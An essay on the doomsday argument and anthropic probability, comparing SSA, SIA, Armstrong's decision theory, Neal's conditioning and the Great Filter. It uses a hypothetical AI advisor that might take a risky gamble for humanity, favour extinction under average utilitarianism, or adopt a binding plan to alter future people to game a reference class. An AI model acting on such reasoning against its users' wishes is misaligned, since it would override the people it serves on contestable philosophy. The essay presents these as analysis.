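SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes. SIA gives it 1/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. Armstrong instead asks how much Beauty should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails, when the experimenters offer her one at every waking.

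Beauty can decide this on Sunday, before there is any doubt about who or when she is. If she adds up the gains and losses of all her wakings, a price of x has an expected value of

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she treats each waking as a separate person and averages over them, the expected value is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

so she should pay no more than 50p. She believes throughout that the coin has an even chance. The adding Beauty bets as if she accepted SIA and the averaging Beauty as if she accepted SSA, but only their values differ.

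Armstrong connects Sunday's plan to what Beauty does on waking by assuming that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless it will forget the commitment or its preferences will change.

In some versions of the puzzle there is no Beauty on Sunday, and a coin flip determines whether one person or two are created. For these versions, he adds the principle that how a situation came about makes no difference if the agents, choices, probabilities and results are the same. The new people should then choose as an earlier Beauty would have wanted. For selfish agents he needs a third principle, that situations with the same joint choices and the same results for each agent call for the same decisions.

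This works for exact copies, who are bound to choose alike. People in different centuries aren't copies, so Armstrong introduces a linking, which is a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, if two similar people both believe they will make the same choice, that belief may lead them to reason their way to the same choice. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected value using the ordinary probabilities.

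### An agent that only seems to expect doom

Average utilitarians who follow this theory can look as if they have accepted the doomsday argument. Armstrong imagines two equally probable events, one that will ensure humanity's survival and one that has nothing to do with it. An average utilitarian must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if the first event happens and a coupon that pays £1 if the second does.

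A pound adds less to average welfare when more people share the average. If humanity survives, there will be Ω people in total, and if it doesn't, there will be a smaller number, ω. The survival coupon pays only if humanity survives, which has probability p, so its expected value is p/Ω. The other coupon pays with probability p whether or not humanity survives, so its expected value is p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω], which is higher.

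Given the users' 95% figure and the two totals in the standard example, the second coupon is worth about 51 times as much as the first, although both have a 95% chance of paying out.

*The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* turns this preference into an apparent probability. A certain payment of £1 is worth (1 − p)/ω + p/Ω to the average utilitarian, and a payment of R on survival is worth Rp/Ω. The agent is therefore indifferent between them when R is [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω] divided by p/Ω. An observer who takes the agent for a total utilitarian will assume that it wants a high payment because it thinks survival unlikely, and will estimate its probability of survival as 1/R, which is

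p' = (p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω].

In the standard example, this gives 1.86%, the same figure that the advisor reached through the doomsday update. The agent believes that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, yet it would give up a certain £1 only for a payout of about £54 if humanity survives. A total utilitarian with the same beliefs would want about £1.05.

The two calculations agree because SSA divides the probability of a birth rank by the size of the population, and an average utilitarian divides the value of a pound by the same number. In Armstrong's account, the agent's bets reflect how much it values a pound rather than how likely it thinks survival is, so he concludes that the risk does not actually increase.

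Two other features of the doomsday argument reappear. The agent's bets on events unrelated to survival look normal, because p' equals p when the population would be the same size either way. The answer also depends on whom the agent includes in its average, just as SSA's answer depends on the reference class.

In the Sleeping Beauty case, an averaging Beauty who also cares about ten other people will pay up to about 65p, close to the 67p that an adding Beauty will pay. Similarly, an average utilitarian who cared about a quadrillion animals as well as humans would bet on humanity's survival as if it had a 94% chance, because the human population would hardly affect the average.

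### What advisors with different values would do

An advisor that follows anthropic decision theory and aims to maximize total welfare would act on the 95%. It would reject the gamble and value the laboratories at a full percentage point, as its users do. If the users are total utilitarians, this is the clearest case in which careful thought about the doomsday argument doesn't change an advisor's actions.

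An average utilitarian advisor is harder to predict. A reader asked whether one should behave as if the risk were higher, by investing in defences or by starting to party. Armstrong answered yes for consistent average utilitarians and no for total utilitarians, but that doesn't tell us whether an average utilitarian would invest in defences or party.

His earlier post, *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, explains why this is difficult. An average utilitarian wants future generations if they will be happier than average, but not if they will be less happy. This preference matters so much that one can hardly isolate the agent's attitude to the risk of extinction itself.

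Suppose everyone up to the 200 billionth person has a welfare of 1 and everyone after that has a welfare of 2. Survival would then almost double the average. The average utilitarian advisor would reject the gamble, since 95% is better than 70%, and would fund the laboratories. It would give up to about 49 billion units of welfare for them, compared with about 4 trillion for a total utilitarian.

If people in the long future would instead have a welfare of only ½, their lives might still be worth living, but they would lower the average. The advisor would then oppose the laboratories and favour the gamble because it might fail. If welfare never changed, the advisor would be indifferent to whether humanity survived.

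These attitudes to survival do not depend on the 1.86%. An average utilitarian advisor can bet as if doom were nearly certain and still reject desperate measures. It can also believe that survival is 95% likely and want to prevent it.

An advisor might also serve users who care only about themselves. Armstrong finds that selfishness can mean more than one thing when a person has copies. Suppose either Beauty or her identical copy, Snow White, is created if the coin lands heads, and both are created if it lands tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she doesn't care what happens to Snow White even when only Snow White exists, and she will pay up to 67p for the coupon. If she cares about whoever has her mind when only one of them exists, she will pay up to 50p.

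This matters less for doomsday than for coupons, because the early end in the standard example would come long after present users had died. As before, users who care only about themselves would reject the gamble, and would fund the laboratories only to protect themselves from diseases in their own lifetimes.

| Whose welfare the advisor serves | Apparent chance of survival in its bets | The gamble | The laboratories |
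|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, added up | 95% | Rejects it | Funds them at their full value |
| Everyone's, averaged, if later people are happier | 1.86% | Rejects it | Funds them, but would pay much less |
| Everyone's, averaged, if later people are less happy | 1.86% | Favours it for its chance of failure | Opposes them |
| Only the present users' own | Depends on what counts as oneself | Rejects it | Funds them for its users' protection |

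### Objections to leaving probability out

In the comments on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong lists seven philosophy journals where he tried to publish the theory, including *Mind*, *Synthese* and the *Journal of Philosophy*. Some rejected the paper at once, and others rejected it after asking for changes. He says the referees either thought the subject unimportant or were committed to treating it as a matter of probability. Some referees blamed his explanations but disagreed about what was wrong with them.

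Armstrong replied that philosophers in this field study anthropic probability, so they see a paper that calls their question meaningless and answers a different one as "an interesting irrelevance". This is only Armstrong's account, but it doesn't suggest that a referee found an error.

A friendlier critic in the same discussion complained that the theory was only part of updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before getting its evidence. Armstrong agreed. He had hoped that presenting it through anthropic puzzles would attract people to the larger theory. *Anthropics*, a later survey of the field, also recommends reasoning about decisions without anthropic probabilities.

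A more serious worry is that the theory makes an advisor's actions depend on moral views that people have disputed for decades. Total utilitarianism implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) sympathised with the main point of Leslie's book but found the doomsday argument unconvincing and criticised Leslie for neglecting the repugnant conclusion.

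Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, but we have just seen that it can imply people should go extinct even if their lives would be good. Users who disagree about how to value future people would have to settle that before they could tell how the advisor should bet.

Armstrong regards this dependence on values as a discovery. He thinks people have argued about probabilities in these puzzles partly because they never specified how much the copies care about one another, and that the right decision follows once they specify it. Defenders of the doomsday argument also have to choose a reference class, and he thinks this choice is easier to understand as a choice about whom to care for.

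Practical conclusions also seem to depend on disputed values. Leslie complained of philosophers who saw no tragedy in extinction, on the grounds that people who never exist have no right to be born. He thought such doctrines would be another threat to our survival if people listened to philosophers. His call for caution would mean little to someone who accepted those doctrines.

The most important objection for the advisor is that people often want to know what is true before they decide what to do. Carlsmith's *An aside on betting in anthropics* separates the two questions with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she is offered a bet at each waking that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She may think the coin has an even chance of being heads and still refuse the bet, because she will lose twice if it landed tails. She might insist on $20 for heads. She can then leave the room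 with the same confidence in heads as before, so her bets don't show that her belief was wrong.

Carlsmith wants to know whether our place in history suggests that we will never reach the stars. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes the related point that rules of belief may rest on basic principles of their own and needn't change with one's values or decision theory. An advisor's users would have good reason to agree, since they wouldn't expect its estimate of humanity's chance of survival to depend on whether the advisor was a total or an average utilitarian.

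Armstrong replies that the usual reasons for having probabilities stop working in these puzzles. If Beauty wants to be right as often as possible, it matters whether she counts experiments or wakings, and the concept of probability doesn't determine which she should count. Arguments that she will lose money unless her beliefs have a certain form can't settle the choice between SSA and SIA unless she has said how much she values her other wakings. Armstrong would answer a question about the probability of being one copy or the other by asking why you need to know it. *Solving the Doomsday argument* similarly treats rival anthropic theories as correct answers to different questions.

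This reply is persuasive about Beauty's copies, who have the same evidence and can't tell themselves apart. It is less persuasive about doomsday, because the users know who they are and roughly what their birth rank is, and whether 200 trillion people will ever live, which is what they want to know, is an ordinary question about the world.

Armstrong has an answer to that question, since his theory uses the users' 95%. But it gets this figure by leaving birth rank out of the evidence, and a defender of SSA thinks birth rank should be included. Armstrong has shown that an agent can make consistent decisions without the doomsday update, and can even appear to have made it, but not that someone who makes the update is wrong about how many people there will be.

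Carlsmith also worries about where the starting probabilities come from. You need some beliefs to decide which commitments to make before considering your own place, and those beliefs may already depend on anthropic reasoning. The users got their 5% from the history of wars, diseases and asteroids, and only a species that had survived all of these could have compiled it. If that record makes the dangers look smaller than they are, an advisor that follows Armstrong's theory will underestimate them, even if it never asks who it is.

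## The view that the argument fails because more observers make one's existence likelier

One can also keep the users' 95% by accepting that birth rank is evidence but holding that your existence is further evidence that exactly offsets it. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses with more people, because each extra person is another person you could have been.

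### How the two factors cancel

Let P(H) be the ordinary probability of a hypothesis H, and N(H) the total number of humans if it is true. SIA weights each hypothesis by its number of observers:

P(H | I exist) ∝ N(H) × P(H).

In the standard example, this gives H1 a weight of 0.05 × 200 billion, or 10 billion, and H2 a weight of 0.95 × 200 trillion, or 190 trillion. The odds of H1 against H2 fall from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Someone who had forgotten their birth rank should therefore be 99.995% confident of the long future.

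By SSA, the probability of having any particular rank r is 1/N(H), so taking your rank into account gives

P(H | I exist, r) ∝ 1/N(H) × N(H) × P(H) = P(H).

Learning your rank multiplies the odds of H1 by a thousand, from 1:19,000 back to 1:19, so the probabilities are again 5% and 95%. The same cancellation works for any number of hypotheses, as long as each allows for at least r people.

The statistician Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, tells a story in which both steps seem right. A sailor regularly visits two women in different ports, and each wants a child with him. He tosses a coin. On tails he will have a child with each woman, and on heads only with the one whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling or which port comes first.

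Your mother had a half chance of having you if the coin landed heads and was certain to have you if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. You then find a copy of the guidebook and see that your city comes first. Your mother would have had you either way, so the probability of heads goes back to 1/2. She existed before the toss and should reach the same answers.

A defender of the doomsday argument can agree with all of this. If the reference class is all humanity, a half-sibling adds one person to billions but doubles the number of the sailor's children, so SSA without SIA also gives 1/3. The two approaches disagree only when the hypotheses imply very different sizes for the whole class. SSA's forecast can therefore also depend on aliens. Olum reports Bostrom's view that the doomsday update would cancel out if there were many alien civilisations that lasted for different lengths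 of time, since we should then have expected to belong to one of the long-lived ones. Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on places that can never affect us.

### From Dieks to Olum

The philosopher Dennis Dieks suggested the rebuttal in 1992. In his notes in *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom credits Dieks with having it first, but adds that Dieks's original paper didn't explain it very clearly or show that the cancellation was exact. Kopf, Krtous and Page did that two years later. Bostrom named and defined the rule because its supporters had never stated it precisely, a fact Ćirković remarks on with some surprise in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*

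Dieks himself has strong reservations about SIA. In a 2001 paper, he called the doomsday argument formally valid but ineffective, because learning when one lives also changes the probabilities one should start from. Bostrom thinks this reasoning amounts to SIA and calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of it, though he says Dieks would vigorously deny this.

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock reached the same cancellation in 1999 using what Bostrom calls the "disembodied souls approach". If people were souls waiting for bodies, each soul would have a better chance of getting one in a world with more bodies. Leslie had already objected that it seems wrong to think we were once souls hoping for bodies.

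Olum's version doesn't need souls. He imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would now put the probability of heads at 99%, while Olum puts it at 50%.

He compares this with two experiments on volunteers. In the first, the experimenter picks people at random from a very large pool, ten if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Being picked favours tails by 100 to 1, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. In the second, she guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands, so being picked is no evidence about the coin, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% probable.

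The doomsday argument treats us as if we were guaranteed to exist, like volunteers guaranteed a place in the experiment. But the experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, because only ten take part if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand participants had no guarantee, although their situation looks the same as yours. Olum adds that insisting that you do exist doesn't help, since a volunteer picked at random can equally say that she was picked.

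He also finds a strange jump in SSA. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number. As that number falls towards zero, SIA gradually reduces the probability of heads to zero, before anyone looks at a room number. SSA keeps it at 1/2 even if heads would create only one person, then drops it to zero if heads would create nobody. A defender of SSA has to explain why going from one observer to none changes the probability so much when going from ten billion to one doesn't change it at all, though the jump is not a contradiction.

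### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of the universe. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true, and a trillion times as many if T2 is true. Ordinary evidence favours neither theory, and physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 is already a trillion times more probable.

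In the doomsday argument, a known birth rank cancels the weight that SIA gives to larger populations. In the philosopher's case the weight remains, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. Suppose the physicists ignore the philosopher and run their experiment, which gives a wrong answer one time in a million, and the result favours T1. The philosopher would still think T2 a million times more probable than T1.

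Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories really were about equally likely before anyone counted observers. He imagines that everyone accepts a single theory in which many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others. Everyone would then agree that we are probably in a large one, and he thinks we should reason the same way about possible universes as about actual ones.

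Olum does allow one way out. Suppose a crank believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". SIA would make his theory nearly certain unless its initial probability were less than about 1 in 10^(10^100). Olum compares this to a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises to give you $10 tomorrow. If you would still refuse when he promised $10 million, your confidence that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps the initial probability of a theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of its universe, which would make T1 and T2 equally likely in the end.

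This penalty has to apply only to the size of the universe. If the advisor also applied it to the number of our descendants, it would first divide the odds of H2 by a thousand. SIA would cancel that penalty, but updating on birth rank would divide the odds by a thousand again, and the probability of H1 would return to 98%. (This and other calculations in this section with no named source extend the published arguments by simple arithmetic.) Olum can reply that the users' 95% comes from evidence about wars and asteroids, which already reflects how hard it is for humanity to grow so large.

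In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that Olum's defence of SIA fails. They think we could still consistently reject both SIA and the doomsday argument, given a developed theory of how our existence filters our observations. In a paper of his own, Ćirković calls SIA an ad hoc rule with no compelling reason behind it. He adds that if SIA counts only observers whose signals could ever reach us, it favours a universe where signals from any distance eventually arrive. Cosmologists have thought since about 1998 that signals from far enough away will never reach us. Olum could avoid this objection by counting every observer, however distant.

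In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), Monton tries to avoid the philosopher's conclusion while keeping SIA. He argues that the doomsday update doesn't require a birth rank. Knowing that you belong to a group of limited size, such as people from Earth, is enough, because that group is a smaller share of a larger total. Coming from Earth would then be a trillion times less probable on T2, which would cancel SIA's preference for it. Bostrom answers that everybody comes from some planet, so everybody would have the same reason to favour T1. Monton's argument depends largely on whether Earth was bound to exist on both theories. If a larger universe made a planet just like ours more likely to form somewhere, the preference for T2 would return.

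SSA can be presumptuous too. In a case of Carlsmith's, T1 and T2 both place Earth at the centre of the universe, but T2 has far more observers elsewhere. SIA is neutral between them because both theories have the same number of observers in our position. SSA favours T1 by a trillion to one because a given observer is much less likely to be at the centre if T2 is true. So the philosopher's overconfidence is a poor reason to prefer SSA to SIA, though it may be a reason to distrust both.

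### Beings that live in stars

SIA can also seem to give a theory no credit for a correct prediction. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets like ours form only in a narrow band of the galaxy, where stars orbit at about the same speed as the spiral arms. Suppose the band contains a tenth of the places where such planets might otherwise form, and that ordinary evidence makes his theory and a "planets everywhere" theory equally likely. Astronomers then discover that the Sun is in the band. Under SSA, this discovery makes Marochnik's theory ten times as probable as its rival, but under SIA the two theories end up equally probable.

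Leslie thought this counted against SIA. Olum replies that the discovery does help Marochnik under SIA, because his theory allowed for fewer observers and so was ten times less probable beforehand.

Neal tests the two answers by imagining that about a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whether or not it has planets. The ones in our Sun learn that the Sun has an inhabited planet and lies in the band. Both theories allow for a planet here, so the star-beings have no reason to prefer either, as SIA also implies. They are like someone who wants to know whether a kind of fish lives only in acidic lakes, and finds it in an acidic lake.

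The star-beings could still agree with SSA if they included both themselves and us in their reference class. But then they would have to favour Marochnik's theory from the start, merely because fewer planets would make star-beings less unusual. Neal thinks this is no more attractive than the doomsday argument itself.

Neal's test covers theories that disagree about how densely observers are spread, but not theories that disagree about the size of the universe, as in Bostrom's story. Neal admits that adding companions would not make the philosopher's certainty seem reasonable there. He argues that we have no sound basis for initial probabilities in such cases, since our experience doesn't prepare us to judge whether space is more likely to be shaped like a sphere or a torus. A supporter of the smaller universe could also add a trillion similar universes to the theory to match the larger universe's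 number of observers. These arguments make the case less clear, but they don't show that the philosopher is right.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal recommends replacing both SSA and SIA with full non-indexical conditioning. "Indexical" information is about which person, place or time is yours. His method uses everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as evidence that somebody with those memories exists.

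Your memories include your approximate birth rank r. Let ε be the tiny probability that the person with that rank would have all your other memories. Then

P(someone with my memories exists | N) = ε if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise.

This probability is the same on H1 and H2, so the users' 5% and 95% don't change. Knowing one's birth rank r only rules out totals smaller than r.

Neal's method usually gives the same answer as combining SSA and SIA, but it doesn't need a reference class. One theory might be that bacteria are intelligent. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, so SIA multiplies the theory's odds by 10^21, and SSA then divides them by the same number because you are human. Neal's method never changes the odds, because intelligent bacteria wouldn't make it more likely that someone with your memories exists.

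He also gives cases where the reasoning behind the doomsday argument seems plainly wrong. In one, the hundred people in a Himalayan village learn that theirs is the highest permanent settlement in the world. They have no idea whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. If birth rank is evidence of a small total, altitude rank should be too, so villagers who began by thinking the two totals equally likely should now think a few million a thousand times as likely as a few billion.

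The method has a problem if the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of you. Somebody with your memories would then almost certainly exist whatever else was true, so their existence would no longer be evidence for anything. Neal estimates that for this to happen, the universe would have to be larger than the part we can see by a factor with about 30 billion digits. But many cosmologists think it may be infinite, and he can only suggest ignoring the problem for now.

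Infinity causes a different problem for SIA. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom (1998) pointed out in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* that SIA makes an infinite universe certain if one is possible at all. Every remaining theory then has infinitely many observers, so counting them can't favour one theory over another. Someone who then uses SSA to ask what share of observers have an early birth rank will again favour theories on which most species die young.

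### Adding a selection step

Brewer and colleagues think Neal left something out. Their method, full indexical conditioning, also takes into account that you are the one doing the reasoning. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask how probable it is both that she exists and that she is the one selected from all the observers there are:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists).

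The existence term comes from Neal and the selection term from SSA. For the doomsday argument, they count Alice's birth rank k as part of what makes her Alice. Only the person at rank k could be her, so the existence term is ε for any total of at least k. With N people to select from, the selection term is 1/N. The product is ε/N, which gives the same doomsday update as SSA.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the result is still ε/N if Alice's existence adds a factor of N, as it does under SIA. They say it would add this factor if her birth rank weren't part of her description, since she could then have been any of N people. But learning her rank would add another factor of 1/N, cancelling the factor of N.

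They say that the update only "mildly" reduces the probability of very large totals. That is fair when the totals are similar in size, but the same formula gives H1 a probability of 98% in the standard example. They also note that a modest factor of 1/N has less effect on people who start with strong evidence, but the users' 95% is too weak to withstand a factor of a thousand.

Their method avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose Alice has no idea how often life and intelligence arise on suitable planets, and spreads her probability evenly over many orders of magnitude for each rate. By Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. With the selection term, she learns only that observers can't be so rare that there would probably have been none.

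| Method | Probability of H1 in the standard example | Odds of T2 against T1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 98% | Even |
| SSA with SIA | 5% | A trillion to one |
| Neal | 5% | A trillion to one, if exact copies are unlikely |
| Brewer and colleagues | 98% | Even |

None of these methods gives both the 5% and even odds. Most people would probably want both, and Bostrom and Ćirković hope a better theory will provide them.

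Brewer and colleagues also reply to a case like the Himalayan village. If Alice learns that she is the last human alive, their method implies that fewer people probably lived before her than she had thought. They accept this conclusion, but point out that she would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, so the effect would be small. They add that any method of inference misleads people who get unusual data. For example, someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about countries would conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States. This defence is reasonable if we can think of ourselves as selected from all the people who will ever live, but many critics deny that we can.

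### Would SIA make an advisor safer?

In the standard example, an advisor that accepted SIA would agree with its users, so it would reject the gamble and fund the disease laboratories. It would have no reason to restrict humanity to 400 billion births, because under SIA the chance of survival doesn't depend on how many people would follow. Like its users, it might still gamble for a future with 400 trillion people.

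The advisor's judgement about other things could be much worse. In Neal's example, you calculate with Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has about a thousand planets like Earth. You redo the calculation with Einstein's theory and get a billion. You make mistakes in about one such calculation in ten, and you had doubted that Einstein's theory would matter here, so you now consider the two answers equally probable. SIA then makes the billion a million times more probable than the thousand, even though you haven't checked your work.

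An advisor that reasoned like this would be biased towards any error that increased the number of observers, and a colleague's objection or a contrary measurement would hardly affect its confidence. Neal thinks the effect is weaker in practice, because many other things could make our existence likely, such as life starting easily. He also thinks a galaxy full of intelligent species would probably have interfered with us by now.

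We see no sign of civilisations spreading through the galaxy, and this also leads to a new argument for doom. Something must usually prevent lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads, and researchers call this obstacle the Great Filter. It may come early, for example if life hardly ever begins, in which case we are already past it. Or it may come late, if most civilisations like ours destroy themselves before they spread.

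Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, compares possible worlds with the filter in different places. In worlds where the filter comes late, many more civilisations reach our stage, so SIA makes it much more likely that the filter is still ahead of us.

The effect could be large, as the standard example shows. Suppose that with an early filter, one planet in a trillion produces a civilisation at our stage, and nearly all of them spread. With a late filter, one planet in a billion does, but only one in a thousand of these civilisations spreads. Either way, about one planet in a trillion produces a civilisation that spreads, so a silent sky is equally likely. If the users give the late filter a probability of 5%, SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand, from 1:19 to 1,000:19, which puts the advisor back at 98%. Birth rank can't cancel this increase, because each of the extra civilisations has its own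 117-billionth person.

Switching to another anthropic rule may not help. Grace's thesis, whose abstract is quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), applies three popular anthropic principles to the Great Filter. All three imply a greater risk of extinction than we would otherwise have thought, although SSA gives different results for some parameter values.

People who have studied Grace's argument have changed their minds in both directions. *SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time, though its author at first saw no flaw in it. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and if civilisations have only recently begun to appear, the sky may be silent because none has had time to spread. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection that its author later withdrew.

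Another objection uses SIA itself. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* accepts that SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject a very severe early filter. But if advanced civilisations can run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA also favours worlds where some civilisations survive long enough to run them. An advisor persuaded by this would worry less about the filter, but it would also believe that it and its users were probably in a simulation, which could affect its advice unpredictably.

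The increase to 98% also comes from letting one unknown explain the whole silence. Neal's own model spreads the explanation over many. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes, f a measure of how likely a species is to interfere, and V the opportunity for others to do so. Then

P(someone like you exists) = p × e^(−fpV).

If life is common, p is higher and your existence is more likely, but another species is also more likely to have got here first. Your existence is most probable when the expected number of interfering species is one. Neal then considers a single factor in f, which could be the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. His average estimate for this factor starts at 11.1% and falls to between 8.9% and 9.7%, depending on V, once he accounts for the lack of any sign of other species. The drop would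 be larger if he had started out less certain about the factor, but it shows that an advisor can treat this lack of signs as discouraging evidence without concluding that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

Hanson accepted Grace's argument. In *Very Bad News* (2010), he said he had "drastically" raised his estimate of existential risk and was now far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. An advisor with the same belief might choose the gamble instead, since a 70% chance looks much better than 2%. This advisor would be harder to dissuade than one relying on birth rank, because a late filter is an ordinary danger that humanity could in principle escape.

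But the silent sky is also evidence about whether such gambles work. If most civilisations at our stage built advisors that took a similar gamble, and 70% succeeded, about 700 times as many civilisations would spread as the late filter allows. So perhaps such gambles nearly always fail. Or perhaps few civilisations last long enough to build an advisor, in which case ours has already survived much of the danger and should carry on without gambling. The gamble makes sense only if many other advisors got this far, could have saved their civilisations by gambling, and decided against it.

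## Objections about who counts as an observer and whether anyone was sampled

An opponent of the doomsday argument who also rejects SIA has to find the fault in SSA itself. SSA doesn't specify your reference class, and nobody made the random draw it describes.

### One person, three forecasts

The doomsday update multiplies the odds of H1 by the size of the reference class under H2 divided by its size under H1. If the class is all humans, the factor is 1,000, as before.

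Now suppose you count only people who know the doomsday argument. If a million people have learnt it so far, and 1% of everyone born from now on will learn it, the class has about 0.83 billion members on H1 and 2 trillion on H2, so the factor is about 2,400. If you instead count all minds, and there are a quadrillion animals and other non-human minds on either hypothesis, the factor is only 1.2.

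| Reference class | Size on H1 | Size on H2 | Probability of H1 after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 98% |
| People who know the argument | 0.83 billion | 2 trillion | 99% |
| Humans and a quadrillion other minds | 1,000.2 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 6% |

(Figures with no named source, here and below, are simple arithmetic on the standard example.)

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* calls this dependence on the reference class the biggest problem with arguments that rest on SSA, because nothing seems to settle whether my class is humans, mammals or philosophers.

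Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics of the argument, used a very narrow reference class to make it look absurd. The class was the minutes of a person's life, counted from the one in which the person first realised that the argument might apply to their own lifespan. Korb and Oliver said that a reader who had just reached minute one should expect to die before finishing their article.

Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, replies that a healthy reader's chance of dying in the next half hour is so small that it would still be small after a large update. He also doubts that the reference class should contain only moments when somebody is aware of the argument. Even if it should, it would have to include other people's moments as well as the reader's, and what we know about how long other people live cancels the shift towards an early death.

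The same reasoning explains his view that the doomsday update would cancel out if we knew of many alien civilisations, some small and some large. Merely suspecting that aliens exist doesn't cancel it. If we have no idea what share of civilisations stay small, our early rank is evidence that the share is high, and so that ours will stay small too.

Brewer and colleagues think the choice of class makes no difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose you enlarge it from *Homo sapiens* to the whole genus *Homo*. The probability of being you is then 1 divided by the number of *Homo*, which equals

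(the share of *Homo* who are *Homo sapiens*) × 1/(the number of *Homo sapiens*).

The larger class keeps the original factor and adds a second unknown. It also gives you a higher rank and so a longer forecast, but the forecast is for *Homo*, not *Homo sapiens*. If the class contained only you, the factor would disappear and you would learn nothing about the total.

Their claim holds in the standard example if humans make up the same share of all minds on both hypotheses, because the factor for H1 is then still 1,000. But if there are a quadrillion other minds on both hypotheses, humans are 0.02% of the class on H1 and 17% on H2. Being human then favours H2 by a factor of about 830, which nearly cancels the evidence from birth rank. Brewer and colleagues accept that beliefs about such quantities are often linked. So the formula may still apply when the class changes, but the forecast depends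 on what you believe about the other minds in the class.

### Succession without extinction

A reference class can also end without anyone dying early. People might gradually alter themselves until their descendants no longer belong to it, or they might leave the future to artificial minds.

Suppose the users' 95% for a long future divides into 30% for 200 trillion humans and 65% for succession, in which beings of a new kind replace humans after about the 200 billionth birth. If the reference class contains only humans, it has 200 billion members under both extinction and succession, so the update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The probability of extinction rises only from 5% to 7%, while that of succession rises from 65% to 93%.

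*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) sets out the doomsday argument with a reference class that covers "humanity and its inheritors". If any long future would contain 200 trillion of these, the probability of extinction rises back to 98%. An advisor that counted only humans would therefore have no reason to gamble, while one that included their successors would seem to have a strong reason.

An advisor might also try to exploit the boundary of the reference class. Suppose its users expect a long future to contain 200 trillion humans, and it adopts a binding plan to alter everyone born after the 200 billionth person enough that they fall outside the class. If it follows evidential decision theory, its estimate of the chance that civilisation survives rises from 1.9% to 95%, even though the plan, like the limit on births, would do nothing to prevent a war.

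Users' birth ranks are equally probable whether humans are succeeded by enhanced descendants or by machines, so birth rank can't show whether succession would be a good outcome. Users who would be glad to have enhanced grandchildren might regard replacement by machines as a disaster.

### Bostrom's proposal to let the class vary

Bostrom's own solution is to let a person's reference class change with what the person knows. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he replaces observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. A person should then reason as if their present moment were drawn at random from the moments in its class.

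He explains the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine also creates a second man, with a white beard, in another room. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on, and we can count each hour as one observer-moment.

If the coin lands tails, there are two moments, and in one of them a man knows that his beard is black. If it lands heads, there are four moments, and again in one of them a man knows that his beard is black. If all these moments are in the same class, the probability of seeing a black beard is 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads. Seeing one therefore lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, which is a small version of the doomsday update.

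Bostrom points out that a man who has seen his beard is in a very different position from one who is still wondering about its colour. If the class contains only moments of seeing a black beard, then seeing one is certain whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. In the same way, people who know that they are among the first 200 billion humans could leave later people out of their class and keep the users' 5%.

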